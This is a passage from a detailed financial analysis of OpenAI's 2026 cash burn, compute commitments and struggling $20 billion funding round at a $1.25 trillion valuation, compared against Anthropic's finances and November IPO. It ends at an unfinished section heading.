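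Cash burn is the better measure of how quickly OpenAI needs money. It is the amount by which the cash the company spends, including on equipment, exceeds the cash its business brings in. OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, about half its adjusted operating loss. At that rate, it wouldn't have needed to raise money soon, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Ran Through $3.7 Billion in Q1 2026* relayed at the time.

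OpenAI's cash burn did not stay at the first quarter's $3.7 billion. On 1 December, The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reported that spending had accelerated sharply in the second half of the year. Subtracting the first quarter from the $45 billion expected for the year leaves $41.3 billion for the other three, or about $13.8 billion each. The operating loss of $13.5 billion is therefore a reasonable approximation of the cash OpenAI was using per quarter by then, although it probably used less than the average in the second quarter and more in the second half.

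### What the money buys

OpenAI's costs came to $34 billion in 2025. According to Gadget Review's *OpenAI’s $34 Billion Burn*, research and development cost $19.2 billion, more than the company's $13.1 billion in revenue. Sales and marketing cost $5.7 billion, five times as much as the year before. The remaining costs, about $9 billion, presumably include much of the cost of running the models for customers.

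Computing is OpenAI's main expense. Training a new model can occupy a huge number of chips for months. Running a finished model takes computing power every time someone sends ChatGPT a message, so that cost grows with use. Most of this use brings in no subscription money. ChatGPT had nearly 100 million paying users in the third quarter, but they made up only 8.5 percent of its weekly users, according to 金融界.

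OpenAI plans to spend more on training new models than on running them. In forecasts from early 2026, the company expected to spend $32 billion on training that year and around $65 billion in 2027, according to The Decoder. The 2026 figure is nearly as much as the $35 billion in revenue expected that year. Through 2030, training would cost nearly $440 billion, about two thirds of the $665 billion that The Decoder reported for training and running models together.

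OpenAI could cut its losses drastically by training less. But its adjusted operating losses for 2026 are heading for about $40 billion, so it would have lost money even without any training, unless training has cost much more than planned. If it stopped training, it would also soon lose customers to companies that kept improving their models.

OpenAI's payments to partners overlap with these computing costs. In 2025, OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion for computing and other items, equal to half of its total costs, while Microsoft paid OpenAI $303 million. Share-based pay, which excludes salaries, cost OpenAI 26 cents for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter.

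### From $1.4 trillion to $600 billion and back up

OpenAI told investors in February that it planned to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030, only months after Altman had said the company had made $1.4 trillion of infrastructure commitments, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Compute Spend Could Hit $600 Billion by 2030* notes.

The two totals cover different periods. The $1.4 trillion was spread over about eight years, while the $600 billion stops at 2030. HSBC, a British bank, estimated that OpenAI's cloud and infrastructure costs would reach $792 billion by 2030 and its total commitments $1.4 trillion by 2033, according to Fortune (2025). On that timetable, the earlier end date explains about three quarters of the $800 billion difference between the totals. The remaining $190 billion or so could be a real reduction or a narrower definition.

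The definition matters because the amount OpenAI plans to spend could be much less than the sum of everything it might buy. The larger total came from deals with many suppliers, and some of those deals gave only a maximum. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why OpenAI’s Trillion-Dollar Compute Web Blurs the Lines Between Procurement and Investment* lists about $300 billion with Oracle and "up to" $22.4 billion with CoreWeave.

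| Date | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | $1.4 trillion | Infrastructure commitments over about eight years |
| Early 2026 | $665 billion | Training and running models through 2030 |
| February 2026 | about $600 billion | Compute spending by 2030 |
| July 2026 | $856 billion | Computing power and infrastructure through 2030 |
| December 2026 | about $750 billion | Compute commitments through 2030 |

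Reports on the October round, including Dina's, still quoted the $600 billion, but a presentation OpenAI prepared in July for a computing deal put the cost at $856 billion. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, points out that this is 43 percent higher, but warns that the July category includes "infrastructure" and may be broader. The $750 billion comes from a Wall Street Journal report in December. It doesn't necessarily contradict the July figure, since OpenAI may plan to spend more than it has signed for.

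The July presentation also forecast total revenue of $840 billion through 2030, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI sees cash burn nearing $280 billion by 2030*. Under OpenAI's plan, five years of revenue would not quite cover computing costs, let alone staff and marketing.

Yet the presentation put the cash burn for those years at $278 billion, down from about $305 billion in a May projection. Stan explains that spending can rise while burn falls because partners finance much of the data centre construction. But those partners will want their money back, so the arrangement delays much of the cost rather than removing it.

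In April, finance chief Friar told colleagues that OpenAI might be unable to pay for future computing contracts if revenue growth didn't pick up, according to Quartz (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal. Board members were also examining the data centre deals more closely. OpenAI called the report "prime clickbait" and said it was "firing on all cylinders", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI called the growth report clickbait*. Growth picked up over the summer but stopped in October and November, so Friar's reported warning applies again, and the computing bill is now larger.

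### How long the new money would last

Dividing $30 billion by $13.5 billion a quarter gives 2.2 quarters. The same sum for $11 billion gives 0.81 of a quarter, or between ten and eleven weeks. The answer changes with the measure:

| Money used per quarter | $30 billion lasts | $20 billion lasts | $11 billion lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $13.5 billion (third-quarter operating loss) | 2.2 quarters | 1.5 quarters | 11 weeks |
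| $10.9 billion (the same without share-based pay) | 2.8 quarters | 1.8 quarters | 13 weeks |
| $13.8 billion (average cash burn, April to December 2026) | 2.2 quarters | 1.5 quarters | 10 weeks |
| $10 billion (OpenAI's cash forecast for 2027) | 3 quarters | 2 quarters | 14 weeks |

The last row uses OpenAI's newest forecast that it will burn $40 billion in cash in 2027, below the $63 billion PitchBook cited in the summer.

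All these calculations count only the new money, but OpenAI already had other funds. It held more than $73 billion in cash and securities at the end of March, up from $40 billion three months earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI burned $3.7bn in the first quarter, The Information reports*. Since it burned $3.7 billion during those months, about $37 billion must have come in, presumably almost all from the March round. Investors had promised $122 billion in that round, so about $85 billion was still to come.

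### The $35 billion that Amazon can hold back

Amazon's $50 billion was the largest commitment in the March round, but Amazon has to pay $35 billion of it only if OpenAI lists on the stock market or reaches a technological milestone, as Bloomberg reported.

That is more than OpenAI sought in the autumn round, even at its original size. By delaying its listing until 2027, OpenAI may also have delayed receiving $35 billion, on top of whatever the listing itself would raise. OpenAI could also get the $35 billion by reaching the milestone, but it and Amazon could disagree about whether a model has done so.

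It isn't clear whether Amazon has since relaxed these terms or paid early, but OpenAI's reported balance suggests that it might have. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it ended September with more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026), and 박 describes this as cash. That is hard to reconcile with what is known about the March round. Without Amazon's conditional money and SoftBank's October instalment, OpenAI could have received at most about $40 billion from that round between April and September. Added to the $73 billion, that makes $113 billion, before subtracting anything OpenAI spent in those six months.

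So either OpenAI received a large sum from another source, such as lenders or Amazon, or the $130 billion includes more than cash. The second explanation seems more likely, because a balance sheet also lists assets such as servers, and Amazon, as a listed company, would have trouble keeping a $35 billion payment secret.

A more cautious estimate subtracts two quarters of average cash burn from the $113 billion, which leaves about $85 billion at the end of September. SoftBank's last instalment and the first close of the autumn round would add $21 billion. Subtracting $14 billion for the fourth quarter and $40 billion for 2027 would leave a little over $50 billion at the end of 2027. This roughly fits a Financial Times report in September that OpenAI was on track to use up its March funding by 2028.

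OpenAI was in no danger of running out of cash that winter, which partly supports its description of the round as "opportunistic". But it will need far more later. It started 2026 with $40 billion. Even if it receives all $122 billion from March and fills a $20 billion round, it will have $182 billion to cover a burn of $278 billion through 2030. The other $96 billion has to come from a listing, loans or further private rounds.

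Loans are a weak option for OpenAI for now. Borrowing is expensive because the big credit rating agencies, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay, haven't rated the company, according to the Financial Times report that Dina relays. Suppliers planning a data centre around a single tenant will also want evidence years ahead that the tenant can pay, so OpenAI has good reason to raise money well before it needs it.

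### Whether growth can close the gap

After the December report of stalled sales, an OpenAI spokesman said the company was in the "very early stages" of realising the technology's economic potential, and pointed to advertising and cybersecurity, according to Landymore. OpenAI has also published an argument that its revenue rises with its computing capacity. Tom's Hardware notes that a cynic could read this as damage control for worried investors. Revenue and capacity have grown together, but the same would happen at a company that spent more to serve more customers, even if it was not on its way to a profit.

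Cheaper computing would also help, but competition may force OpenAI to pass the savings on to customers. Bloomberg's report, as published in The Straits Times under the title *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), credited the strong third quarter partly to "aggressive price cuts". Lower prices may lead customers to use the models more, but OpenAI would then need more chips.

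OpenAI's forecast of how much cash it will burn over 2026 and 2027 has risen only slightly since February, from $82 billion to $85 billion. It now expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, up from $25 billion, and $40 billion in 2027, down from $57 billion. In February, it did not expect to bring in more cash than it spent until 2030, when it forecast a surplus of $39 billion.

The smaller cash burn in 2027 depends on revenue tripling to about $105 billion. From November's annualised $50 billion, OpenAI would need to grow nearly 10 percent a month until the end of 2027. It grew faster than that in the third quarter, when a 77 percent rise averaged about 21 percent a month, but it barely grew in the following two months.

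OpenAI's record suggests that its cost forecasts deserve at least as much doubt as its revenue forecasts. In summer 2025 it told investors to expect $13 billion of sales and about $22 billion of spending that year, according to Fortune (2025). Sales met the forecast, but costs reached $34 billion. Some of the difference may be items that the forecast left out, such as share-based pay. Such omissions explain less of the overrun in 2026, when cash burn is about 80 percent above the February forecast while revenue is heading for $35 billion, close to the $36 billion in the July presentation.

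OpenAI's loss in 2027 will depend heavily on its sales, as a rough projection shows. If quarterly costs keep rising by $4.1 billion, as they did in the second and third quarters of 2026, they will total about $141 billion in 2027. If revenue tripled to $105 billion, the adjusted operating loss would be about $36 billion, close to the $40 billion of cash that OpenAI expects to burn. If revenue only doubled to $70 billion, the loss would be about $71 billion. Serving fewer customers would reduce costs somewhat, but OpenAI would still need tens of billions of dollars more than it has planned for.

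## Whether $1.25 trillion was a fair price, measured against Anthropic

The $1.25 trillion valuation was 25 times OpenAI's annualised revenue. Anthropic, which sells similar models to many of the same customers, listed four weeks later at about 22 times its own. That difference is small and depends partly on accounting. Their losses differed much more. In the third quarter, OpenAI lost $13.5 billion from its operations and Anthropic lost $567 million.

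A revenue multiple is a company's valuation divided by its yearly or annualised revenue. OpenAI's changed twice in a month:

| Price | Annualised revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| $1.4 trillion, as first pitched | $70 billion | 20 |
| $1.4 trillion, after the revenue correction | $50 billion | 28 |
| $1.25 trillion | $50 billion | 25 |

The correction raised the multiple from 20 times revenue to 28, and the price cut lowered it to 25. An investor who had thought 20 was fair in September now had to pay a quarter more for each dollar of sales, even after the discount. But for anyone who had known about the $50 billion from the start, the multiple fell from 28 to 25.

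The price also looks modest compared with OpenAI's March funding round. Investors then valued the company, including the new money, at 35 times annualised revenue. On the same basis, the October valuation was a little over 25 times revenue, because revenue had roughly doubled while the valuation rose by half.

### Anthropic's May round and its results

Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a post-money valuation of $965 billion, according to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*. That month it disclosed annualised revenue of $47 billion (Quartz, 2026). The valuation was about 21 times that revenue, or about 19 times excluding the $65 billion raised.

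OpenAI first pitched a valuation of $1.4 trillion, which was 20 times its revenue of $70 billion as calculated by Anthropic's accounting method. Nobody has reported that OpenAI derived the valuation from Anthropic's May price, but applying Anthropic's two multiples to $70 billion gives between $1.34 trillion and $1.44 trillion. If OpenAI did derive it that way, the same calculation no longer supported $1.4 trillion once the revenue figure fell to $50 billion.

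By November Anthropic had published its accounts. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, took the latest results from the company's amended prospectus. The table sets them beside OpenAI's, which come from leaks:

| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth on the second quarter | 49 percent | 47 percent |
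| Growth on a year earlier | almost threefold | twelvefold |
| Operating loss | $13.5 billion | $567 million |
| Operating loss per dollar of revenue | $1.35 | 3 cents |
| Adjusted operating result | loss of $10.9 billion | profit of about $2.6 billion |

Both adjusted results leave out share-based pay. Anthropic's also leaves out $2 billion of charges for matching its employees' charitable donations.

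Anthropic did worse in the third quarter than in the second, when its revenue grew by 144 percent and it made an operating profit of $974 million. It returned to a loss in the third quarter and blamed this mainly on renting computing capacity for short periods, which costs much more than its long contracts. It also gave up about $600 million of revenue through price cuts and discounts.

Anthropic's net loss looks far worse, at $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, but $94 billion of that was an accounting charge related to financing agreements, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). This non-cash charge grew because Anthropic's valuation rose, much like the $30 billion charge in OpenAI's 2025 accounts.

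Anthropic was close to covering its costs, while OpenAI's costs were more than twice its revenue. Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half, according to The Register's report quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the company profitable, which is a little generous, and points to positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the same six months.

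### What the listing raised, and at what price

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November, raising $81.3 billion. Some reports say it raised more than $100 billion. *Anthropic IPO Raises $107B at $1.5T Valuation* (Blake, 2026) explains that the higher figure includes another $26 billion of shares that companies including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD bought in private placements, which are sales to chosen investors outside the public offering.

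The right figure for the IPO is $81.3 billion, but $107 billion better measures how much investors put into Anthropic shares that month. Some of that money may not have reached the company, because Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) said that existing shareholders would sell some of the shares and keep the proceeds. The first version left the number of those shares blank.

Anthropic's listing set a record only for the amount raised before banks bought extra shares. SpaceX initially raised $75 billion in June, and $85.7 billion in total after its banks used their option to buy more shares, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). Anthropic's banks had a similar option.

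Reports of Anthropic's valuation conflict even more. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts it at about $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day, when the shares closed at $97.17. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) puts it at $1.3 trillion, using nearly the same share price. Dividing each valuation by the share price gives about 18 billion and 13.4 billion shares, respectively.

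The larger share count is probably the fully diluted one, which includes shares the company has promised but not yet issued, for example to employees. Singh, in *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?*, found the same split between the two counts in the prospectus before the sale. Private funding rounds normally use the fully diluted count, so the valuation to compare with OpenAI's is $1.5 trillion at the offer price. Using the smaller count, which puts Anthropic below OpenAI at $1.1 trillion, would mix two ways of counting.

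Whether Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation at its offer price was a disappointment depends on when expectations were set. In August, six of its backers told the Financial Times that they expected it to list at $2 trillion, which Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO*, calculated was 43 times the company's last disclosed revenue. The offer price valued Anthropic a quarter below that. But the company itself had aimed for only $1.26 trillion to $1.4 trillion, according to The Information's *The Anthropic-OpenAI Valuation Gap*. At the bottom of that range, Anthropic would have been worth slightly less than OpenAI including the money OpenAI raised in its new round.

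The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026) reported that demand then pushed the offer price above the range of $70 to $78 a share that Anthropic had planned in November. The offer price still valued the company at less than the $2 trillion its backers had hoped for in the summer. The company briefly reached that value when the shares opened at $111.50, and the shares closed 17 percent above the offer price.

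### Both companies on one accounting basis

Anthropic reports gross revenue from its cloud sales, while OpenAI reports net revenue from at least some of its partner sales. Futurum Group argued in June that investors should judge Anthropic on net revenue, which would be about 8 percent lower if the 2025 proportions still hold.

Multiplying OpenAI's revenue for the whole quarter by four also understates its size by the end of the quarter, because September revenue was well above the quarter's monthly average. Anthropic's September figure has to be estimated. Its annualised revenue passed $65 billion in July, according to KSL, and averaged $68 billion over the quarter, which suggests about $71 billion in September, or $65 billion net.

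These are the multiples for OpenAI at $1.25 trillion and Anthropic at $1.5 trillion:

| Revenue measure | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter times four, each company's own method | 31 | 22 |
| Third quarter times four, both net | 31 | 24 |
| Third quarter times four, both gross | 22 | 22 |
| September annualised, both net | 25 | about 23 |

The gross comparison favors OpenAI most, but it is the least convincing because OpenAI's partners appear to keep so much of the money. The last row is probably the fairest comparison. OpenAI's revenue stayed near its September level through November, so September wasn't an outlier.

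In that row, OpenAI cost about 9 percent more per dollar of revenue than Anthropic did at its offer price. Unlike OpenAI's $1.25 trillion, Anthropic's $1.5 trillion includes the money it was raising. Subtracting the full $107 billion lowers Anthropic's multiple to about 21 times revenue and raises OpenAI's premium to 17 percent.

At Anthropic's multiple, OpenAI's valuation would have been between $1.07 trillion and $1.15 trillion. That range is just below the $1.2 trillion that investors reportedly offered in September, before OpenAI asked for more.

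### The case for OpenAI's price

A premium of 9 to 17 percent isn't much if OpenAI was growing faster, and in October it seemed to be. Its annualised revenue had risen by 77 percent during the third quarter, while Anthropic's had probably risen by less than 10 percent between July and September. Growth of 50 percent in the next quarter would have taken OpenAI's annualised revenue to $75 billion, and the October valuation would then have been 17 times revenue. Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, had described a "vertical wall of demand" in the spring, according to Fortune (2026), and the summer's sales supported that description.

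ChatGPT's reach is harder to value but may be worth more. ChatGPT had around 1.1 billion weekly users in the third quarter, about a billion of whom paid nothing. Advertising brings in $3 billion a year at the latest rate, or roughly $3 per free user. If OpenAI could raise that to $13, it would add $10 billion a year, a fifth of its current revenue, without any new users. Anthropic has concentrated on business customers and has less to gain from advertising.

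OpenAI is also catching up in Anthropic's main market. Landymore noted that business customers brought in a little over 40 percent of OpenAI's revenue in March and more than half by November. Total revenue doubled over roughly the same period, so business revenue must have grown from about $10 billion a year to more than $25 billion. Companies tend to build software around a model and train staff to use it, which makes these customers somewhat harder for a rival to win back.

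OpenAI's models were good enough to win such customers. Mowshowitz wrote in October that Anthropic had struggled relative to OpenAI in the third quarter, because people disliked several of its Opus models and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. Anthropic's revenue lead was also recent, since OpenAI had the higher quarterly revenue until the second quarter of 2026. The News International's *OpenAI's struggles come to the surface* (2026) quotes the Financial Times as saying it was too soon to say that OpenAI had missed its chance to lead the industry.

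Anthropic also carries large risks. It has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, compared with about $750 billion for OpenAI through 2030. Anthropic must pay $70 billion of its total within 12 months, slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate. It has to keep growing quickly to stay near break-even, and a buyer worried about OpenAI's computing bills should also worry about Anthropic's.

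### The case against it

A revenue multiple ignores differences in profitability between OpenAI and Anthropic, but shareholders ultimately get paid from profits. At its third-quarter revenue rate and adjusted margin of 15 percent, Anthropic would make an adjusted profit of about $10 billion a year. Its offer price was around 150 times that, which is already very expensive. OpenAI has no profit, so the same ratio can't be calculated for it. Even with a 25 percent profit margin, a price of 25 times revenue would be 100 times profit.

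OpenAI's losses will also shrink each investor's share of the company. Under its own plan, it must raise about $96 billion by 2030, on top of the money it raised in March and a full $20 billion round. Selling that much stock at the October price would reduce each existing holder's stake by 7 percent. OpenAI could borrow some of the money instead, but lenders would be repaid before shareholders got anything.

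In June, Rolfes (2026) tried to put a number on the difference in quality. PitchBook's scorecard gave Anthropic 8.2 out of 10 and OpenAI 4.8, so investors were paying $118 billion per point for Anthropic and $178 billion for OpenAI. At the autumn prices, the same scores work out to $183 billion and $260 billion per point. The scores are one firm's judgement, and dividing a valuation by them suggests more precision than they have. Still, by this measure OpenAI was already more expensive for its quality than Anthropic before the autumn round, and it remained so at the new prices.

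OpenAI's figures also seemed less reliable than Anthropic's, and a careful buyer pays less when the figures may change again. Anthropic told investors to expect a second-quarter operating profit of $559 million on revenue of $10.9 billion, and delivered $974 million on $11.6 billion. OpenAI's September figure fell by $20 billion within nine days, and its November revenue missed the company's own forecast. Prospective investors complained to the Financial Times that OpenAI's finances were opaque, according to Landymore.

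The strongest argument against the price is that OpenAI's growth stopped. Reuters' sources expected Anthropic to reach $100 billion of annualised revenue by the end of the year, or about $92 billion net. If it does and its valuation stays at the first-day level of $1.75 trillion, its multiple of net revenue will fall to 19. At that multiple, OpenAI would be worth about $950 billion if its revenue stayed at $50 billion. The $100 billion forecast predates Anthropic's slower third quarter and may be too high, though Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up again.

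An investor who signed in October could reasonably defend the $1.25 trillion valuation as including a modest premium over Anthropic's for faster growth. By the end of November, OpenAI was no longer growing faster, and the price looked too high, probably by $100 billion or more.

### Selling private shares beside a listed rival

Until November, investors who wanted a direct stake in a leading AI developer usually had to buy privately, on whatever terms the company accepted. Anthropic was the first purely AI-focused company to offer shares to the public, according to the BBC, as cited by Inquisitr. When such stakes are scarce, a private company can charge more for its shares, and OpenAI lost much of that advantage when Anthropic's shares began trading.

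The listing also gave buyers a price to check OpenAI's against, as Pritchard (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round*, pointed out. The check takes a minute. Divide Anthropic's valuation by its net annualised revenue, then multiply the result by OpenAI's $50 billion. On 19 November, the first day of trading, this would have given three different answers:

| Anthropic's share price | Anthropic's valuation | Multiple | OpenAI at the same multiple |
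|---|---|---|---|
| $83 (offer) | $1.5 trillion | 23 | $1.15 trillion |
| $111.50 (open) | $2.01 trillion | 31 | $1.54 trillion |
| $97.17 (close) | $1.75 trillion | 27 | $1.34 trillion |

OpenAI's price, including $20 billion of new money, is the same multiple of revenue as Anthropic's when Anthropic's shares trade at about $92. At the first day's close, OpenAI was therefore slightly cheap judged on revenue alone. The spread of almost $400 billion within a few hours is a reason not to rely too heavily on any single day's comparison.

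Movement in Anthropic's share price is still awkward for OpenAI, whose own price was fixed in October. If Anthropic's shares rise, investors can get the gain by owning Anthropic, but if they fall, OpenAI's price looks out of date and investors can wait for another cut or ask for one. Investors should also want a discount on OpenAI's shares because they probably can't sell them until after a listing in 2027, whereas they could sell Anthropic's the next morning. A 10 percent discount would reduce the $1.15 trillion in the first row to about $1.03 trillion.

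The two companies were also competing for the same investors' money. Microsoft and Nvidia, which both own shares in OpenAI, bought into Anthropic's private placements. Anthropic set aside up to 20 percent of the shares in its IPO for individuals (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). That is as much as $16 billion, more than five times what OpenAI raised from individuals through their banks in March. An adviser to wealthy investors told the Financial Times that not one client was interested in OpenAI's new round.

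An investor in both companies told the newspaper, "The biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI." That may overstate the IPO's effect, since AI shares in general were falling, OpenAI's sales had stalled, and investors had balked at OpenAI's price a month before they could buy Anthropic on the market.

Anthropic's listing could also help OpenAI. It showed that the stock market would absorb more than $80 billion of an AI developer's shares, which makes OpenAI's own listing look more achievable. Blake expects venture capital funds that backed Anthropic to return their gains to clients, who usually put much of the money into new funds. Some of it could reach OpenAI. But early investors normally have to hold their shares for months after a listing, so this money would come too late for a round that OpenAI was trying to fill in December.

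## How much money had arrived by early December

Investors had wired about $11 billion to OpenAI by 6 November, and that was still the best-supported total at the start of December. It was a little over half of the $20 billion OpenAI was by then seeking, and 37 percent of the $30 billion it had first asked for. A mid-November report gave a total of $15 billion, which probably includes money that investors had promised but not yet paid.

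### The deadline at the end of October

OpenAI gave investors until Friday 30 October to commit. That day the Financial Times reported that the company had cut its target from $30 billion to about $20 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*). Some investors had reduced their commitments while AI shares were falling, and the newspaper expected the first close to bring in less than $20 billion. Sources told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had raised less than half of its original goal, or less than $15 billion.

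The Nasdaq fell 2.9 percent on the day of the deadline, leaving it 7.8 percent below its 6 October record. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, had fallen 12 percent the day before, after it published its results.

OpenAI had lowered its price the week before, but this time the price stayed at $1.25 trillion and the round shrank. That makes sense if each investor was reacting alone. An investor who wants to risk less can halve its commitment without anyone's agreement, but to get a lower price it has to persuade OpenAI, which then has to offer the same price to everyone else.

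OpenAI missed its goal for the end of October, even after lowering the price to try to meet it. On 6 November, investors sent it $11 billion, more than it raised in its whole October 2024 round. *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall* (Tangermann, 2026) therefore overstated the problem on 2 November when it described investors as refusing to put in more money.

### Why OpenAI took the first $11 billion

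Bloomberg reported the first close on 6 November. One of its sources expected the rest within weeks, bringing the total to up to $20 billion, according to 凤凰网. A separate Reuters source said OpenAI had received $11 billion, according to *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*.

The obvious reason for OpenAI not to wait and close once with the full $20 billion is that investors can back out until they have signed and paid. Several had just done so, and OpenAI could have lost more after another bad week for AI shares. OpenAI also wanted to finish before Anthropic's listing because the two companies draw on similar investors, according to Reuters reporting that Dina relays. The first close came 12 days before Anthropic sold its shares, but OpenAI had to look for the rest of the money afterwards.

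A first close also makes the price harder to renegotiate. Until someone buys shares at the $1.25 trillion valuation, it is a proposal that any large investor can try to bargain down. After selling $11 billion of shares at that valuation, OpenAI would have to justify any later discount to the investors who had already paid more.

OpenAI can also point to the sale to persuade hesitant investors. Sarah Friar, the finance chief, did roughly this within days, saying the round was still open and valued OpenAI at almost one and a half times its March valuation, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Ongoing Raise Carries a Valuation Nearly 50% Above March* (2026). That matches the reported $1.25 trillion, so her statement is a rare near-confirmation of the price by a named executive.

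OpenAI also took money in stages in 2025, so doing so isn't in itself a sign of trouble, but demand was very different then. When it sold $8.3 billion of shares that August, investors wanted about five times as many as it was offering, according to Fortune (2025). Early backers were reportedly frustrated because OpenAI gave them fewer shares to make room for new investors.

### What a half-filled round can cost

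A first close is risky if the rest of the money doesn't follow. The keenest investors usually pay first, so those who remain have doubts or better uses for their money. They can also see from the reports of $11 billion and a target of up to $20 billion that as much as $9 billion is missing. If OpenAI had waited and closed once on $14 billion, for example, it could have presented that as the size of the round.

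The fixed price can also become a problem if the market falls. Suppose OpenAI could sell the remaining $9 billion of shares only at a valuation of $1.1 trillion. The first group's $11 billion of shares would then be worth $9.7 billion. To compensate these investors in full, OpenAI would have to give them about $1.3 billion of extra shares, roughly a tenth of one percent of the company's value. The publicity would do more harm, since OpenAI would be cutting its price for the second time in a few months, and shareholders who value their holdings at the latest price might have to write them down.

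This may be why OpenAI has kept the price and given investors more time. An extension doesn't require the company to admit the price was wrong, though it suggests that too few investors were willing to pay it.

### Reports of $11 billion and $15 billion

The $15 billion figure dates from the morning of 12 November, when an X account called Wall St. Engine, crediting CNBC, posted that OpenAI had raised that amount at a $1.25 trillion valuation. 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) reproduces the post and cites no other source. Almost three weeks later, the Financial Times still put the total at about $11 billion.

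| Date | Reported by | OpenAI was seeking | OpenAI had |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 October | CNBC | up to $30 billion | nothing signed |
| 30 October | Financial Times and The Wall Street Journal | about $20 billion | less than $15 billion |
| 6 November | Bloomberg and Reuters | up to $20 billion | about $11 billion, paid |
| 12 November | CNBC, as relayed on X | | $15 billion |
| 1 December | Financial Times | up to $20 billion | about $11 billion |

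The two figures may measure different things. OpenAI counted commitments when it announced the $122 billion it raised in March. If CNBC did the same, OpenAI could have had $11 billion in cash and another $4 billion in signed commitments. This would fit the Journal's report that OpenAI had somewhat less than $15 billion at the end of October.

It's also possible that another $4 billion arrived between 6 and 12 November, and that the Financial Times was giving only the size of the first close. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) gives the newspaper's figure as about $11 billion "secured so far in a first close", which leaves a little room for this reading. But the newspaper had spoken to six people familiar with the fundraising, for a story about how hard it was to find the remaining money. An extra $4 billion would have been almost half of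 that money, so it would be odd for all six to leave it out.

The $15 billion figure is also less well sourced. 24/7 Wall St. writes as if the round had closed, but Friar had just said it was open, and the Financial Times found it still open in December. That mistake is in the commentary around the post, so it doesn't show that CNBC's number was wrong. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) also gives about $11 billion, but it seems to rely on the same Financial Times story, so it adds little confirmation.

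The safest reading is that OpenAI had received $11 billion and might have had promises of another $4 billion. Even if it had received the full $15 billion, it was $5 billion short of its reduced target and had half of what it wanted in September.

### What investors and advisers said about demand

The Financial Times published its story on 1 December, 25 days after Bloomberg's source said they expected the rest of the money within weeks. According to Faisal, the story said that investors were balking at the valuation and OpenAI's need for cash, and that OpenAI had given them more time to commit.

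The financial adviser whose wealthy clients had no interest in the round also told the newspaper there had been "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors. If that is accurate, OpenAI's position had reversed since August 2025, when existing investors complained that it wouldn't sell them enough. Two investors said OpenAI might have to list at less than $1.25 trillion unless sentiment towards AI improved.

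All of these people were unnamed, and some may have had reasons to sound gloomy. An investor still in talks gains if OpenAI looks short of buyers, because the company may then offer a lower price or better terms. An existing backer that doesn't want to invest more can refuse more easily if others are refusing too. The adviser had less to gain, but one adviser's clients are a small sample, and those clients may have been waiting for a separate sale to individuals that OpenAI was planning.

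The two investors who expected a lower listing price are harder to judge. They are more believable if they already owned OpenAI shares, because they were talking down their own investment, but if they were deciding whether to buy, their warning could also have helped them get a lower price.

But the people who said they expected the money within weeks may also have had an interest in saying so, since a round is easier to fill when investors think it is nearly full. OpenAI's actions are better evidence than anyone's statements. It cut its target by a third and then gave investors more time, and a company with enough investors has no reason to do either.

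Some of the weakness had little to do with OpenAI. Landymore points to worries about spending across the AI industry and fears of a regulatory crackdown after the Democrats swept the midterm elections. One investor told the Financial Times that the "air has come out of the bubble". But the state of the market can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic, which had smaller losses and offered shares that investors could resell, sold more than $80 billion of shares to the public in the same month.

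The newspaper's commentary treated OpenAI's ability to raise cash as a core concern, second only to its valuation, according to The News International. The newspaper suspected that OpenAI most feared becoming "the Lyft to an Uber or the Pepsi to a Coca-Cola". A round that stays half full for a month makes that comparison more believable.

OpenAI responded by pointing the Financial Times to its fast growth in the third quarter and saying it now had 1.2 billion weekly users. Neither shows whether the round was filling up. The growth figures also stop at the end of September, and investors deciding in December would care more about the two flat months that followed.

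In Faisal's account of the reply, OpenAI doesn't dispute the $11 billion. If the company had received $15 billion, saying so would have been the simplest way to make the story look out of date. The lack of a denial is only weak evidence that it had received less, though, because companies often refuse to discuss the size of a round while they are still selling shares.

### How OpenAI could make up the missing $9 billion

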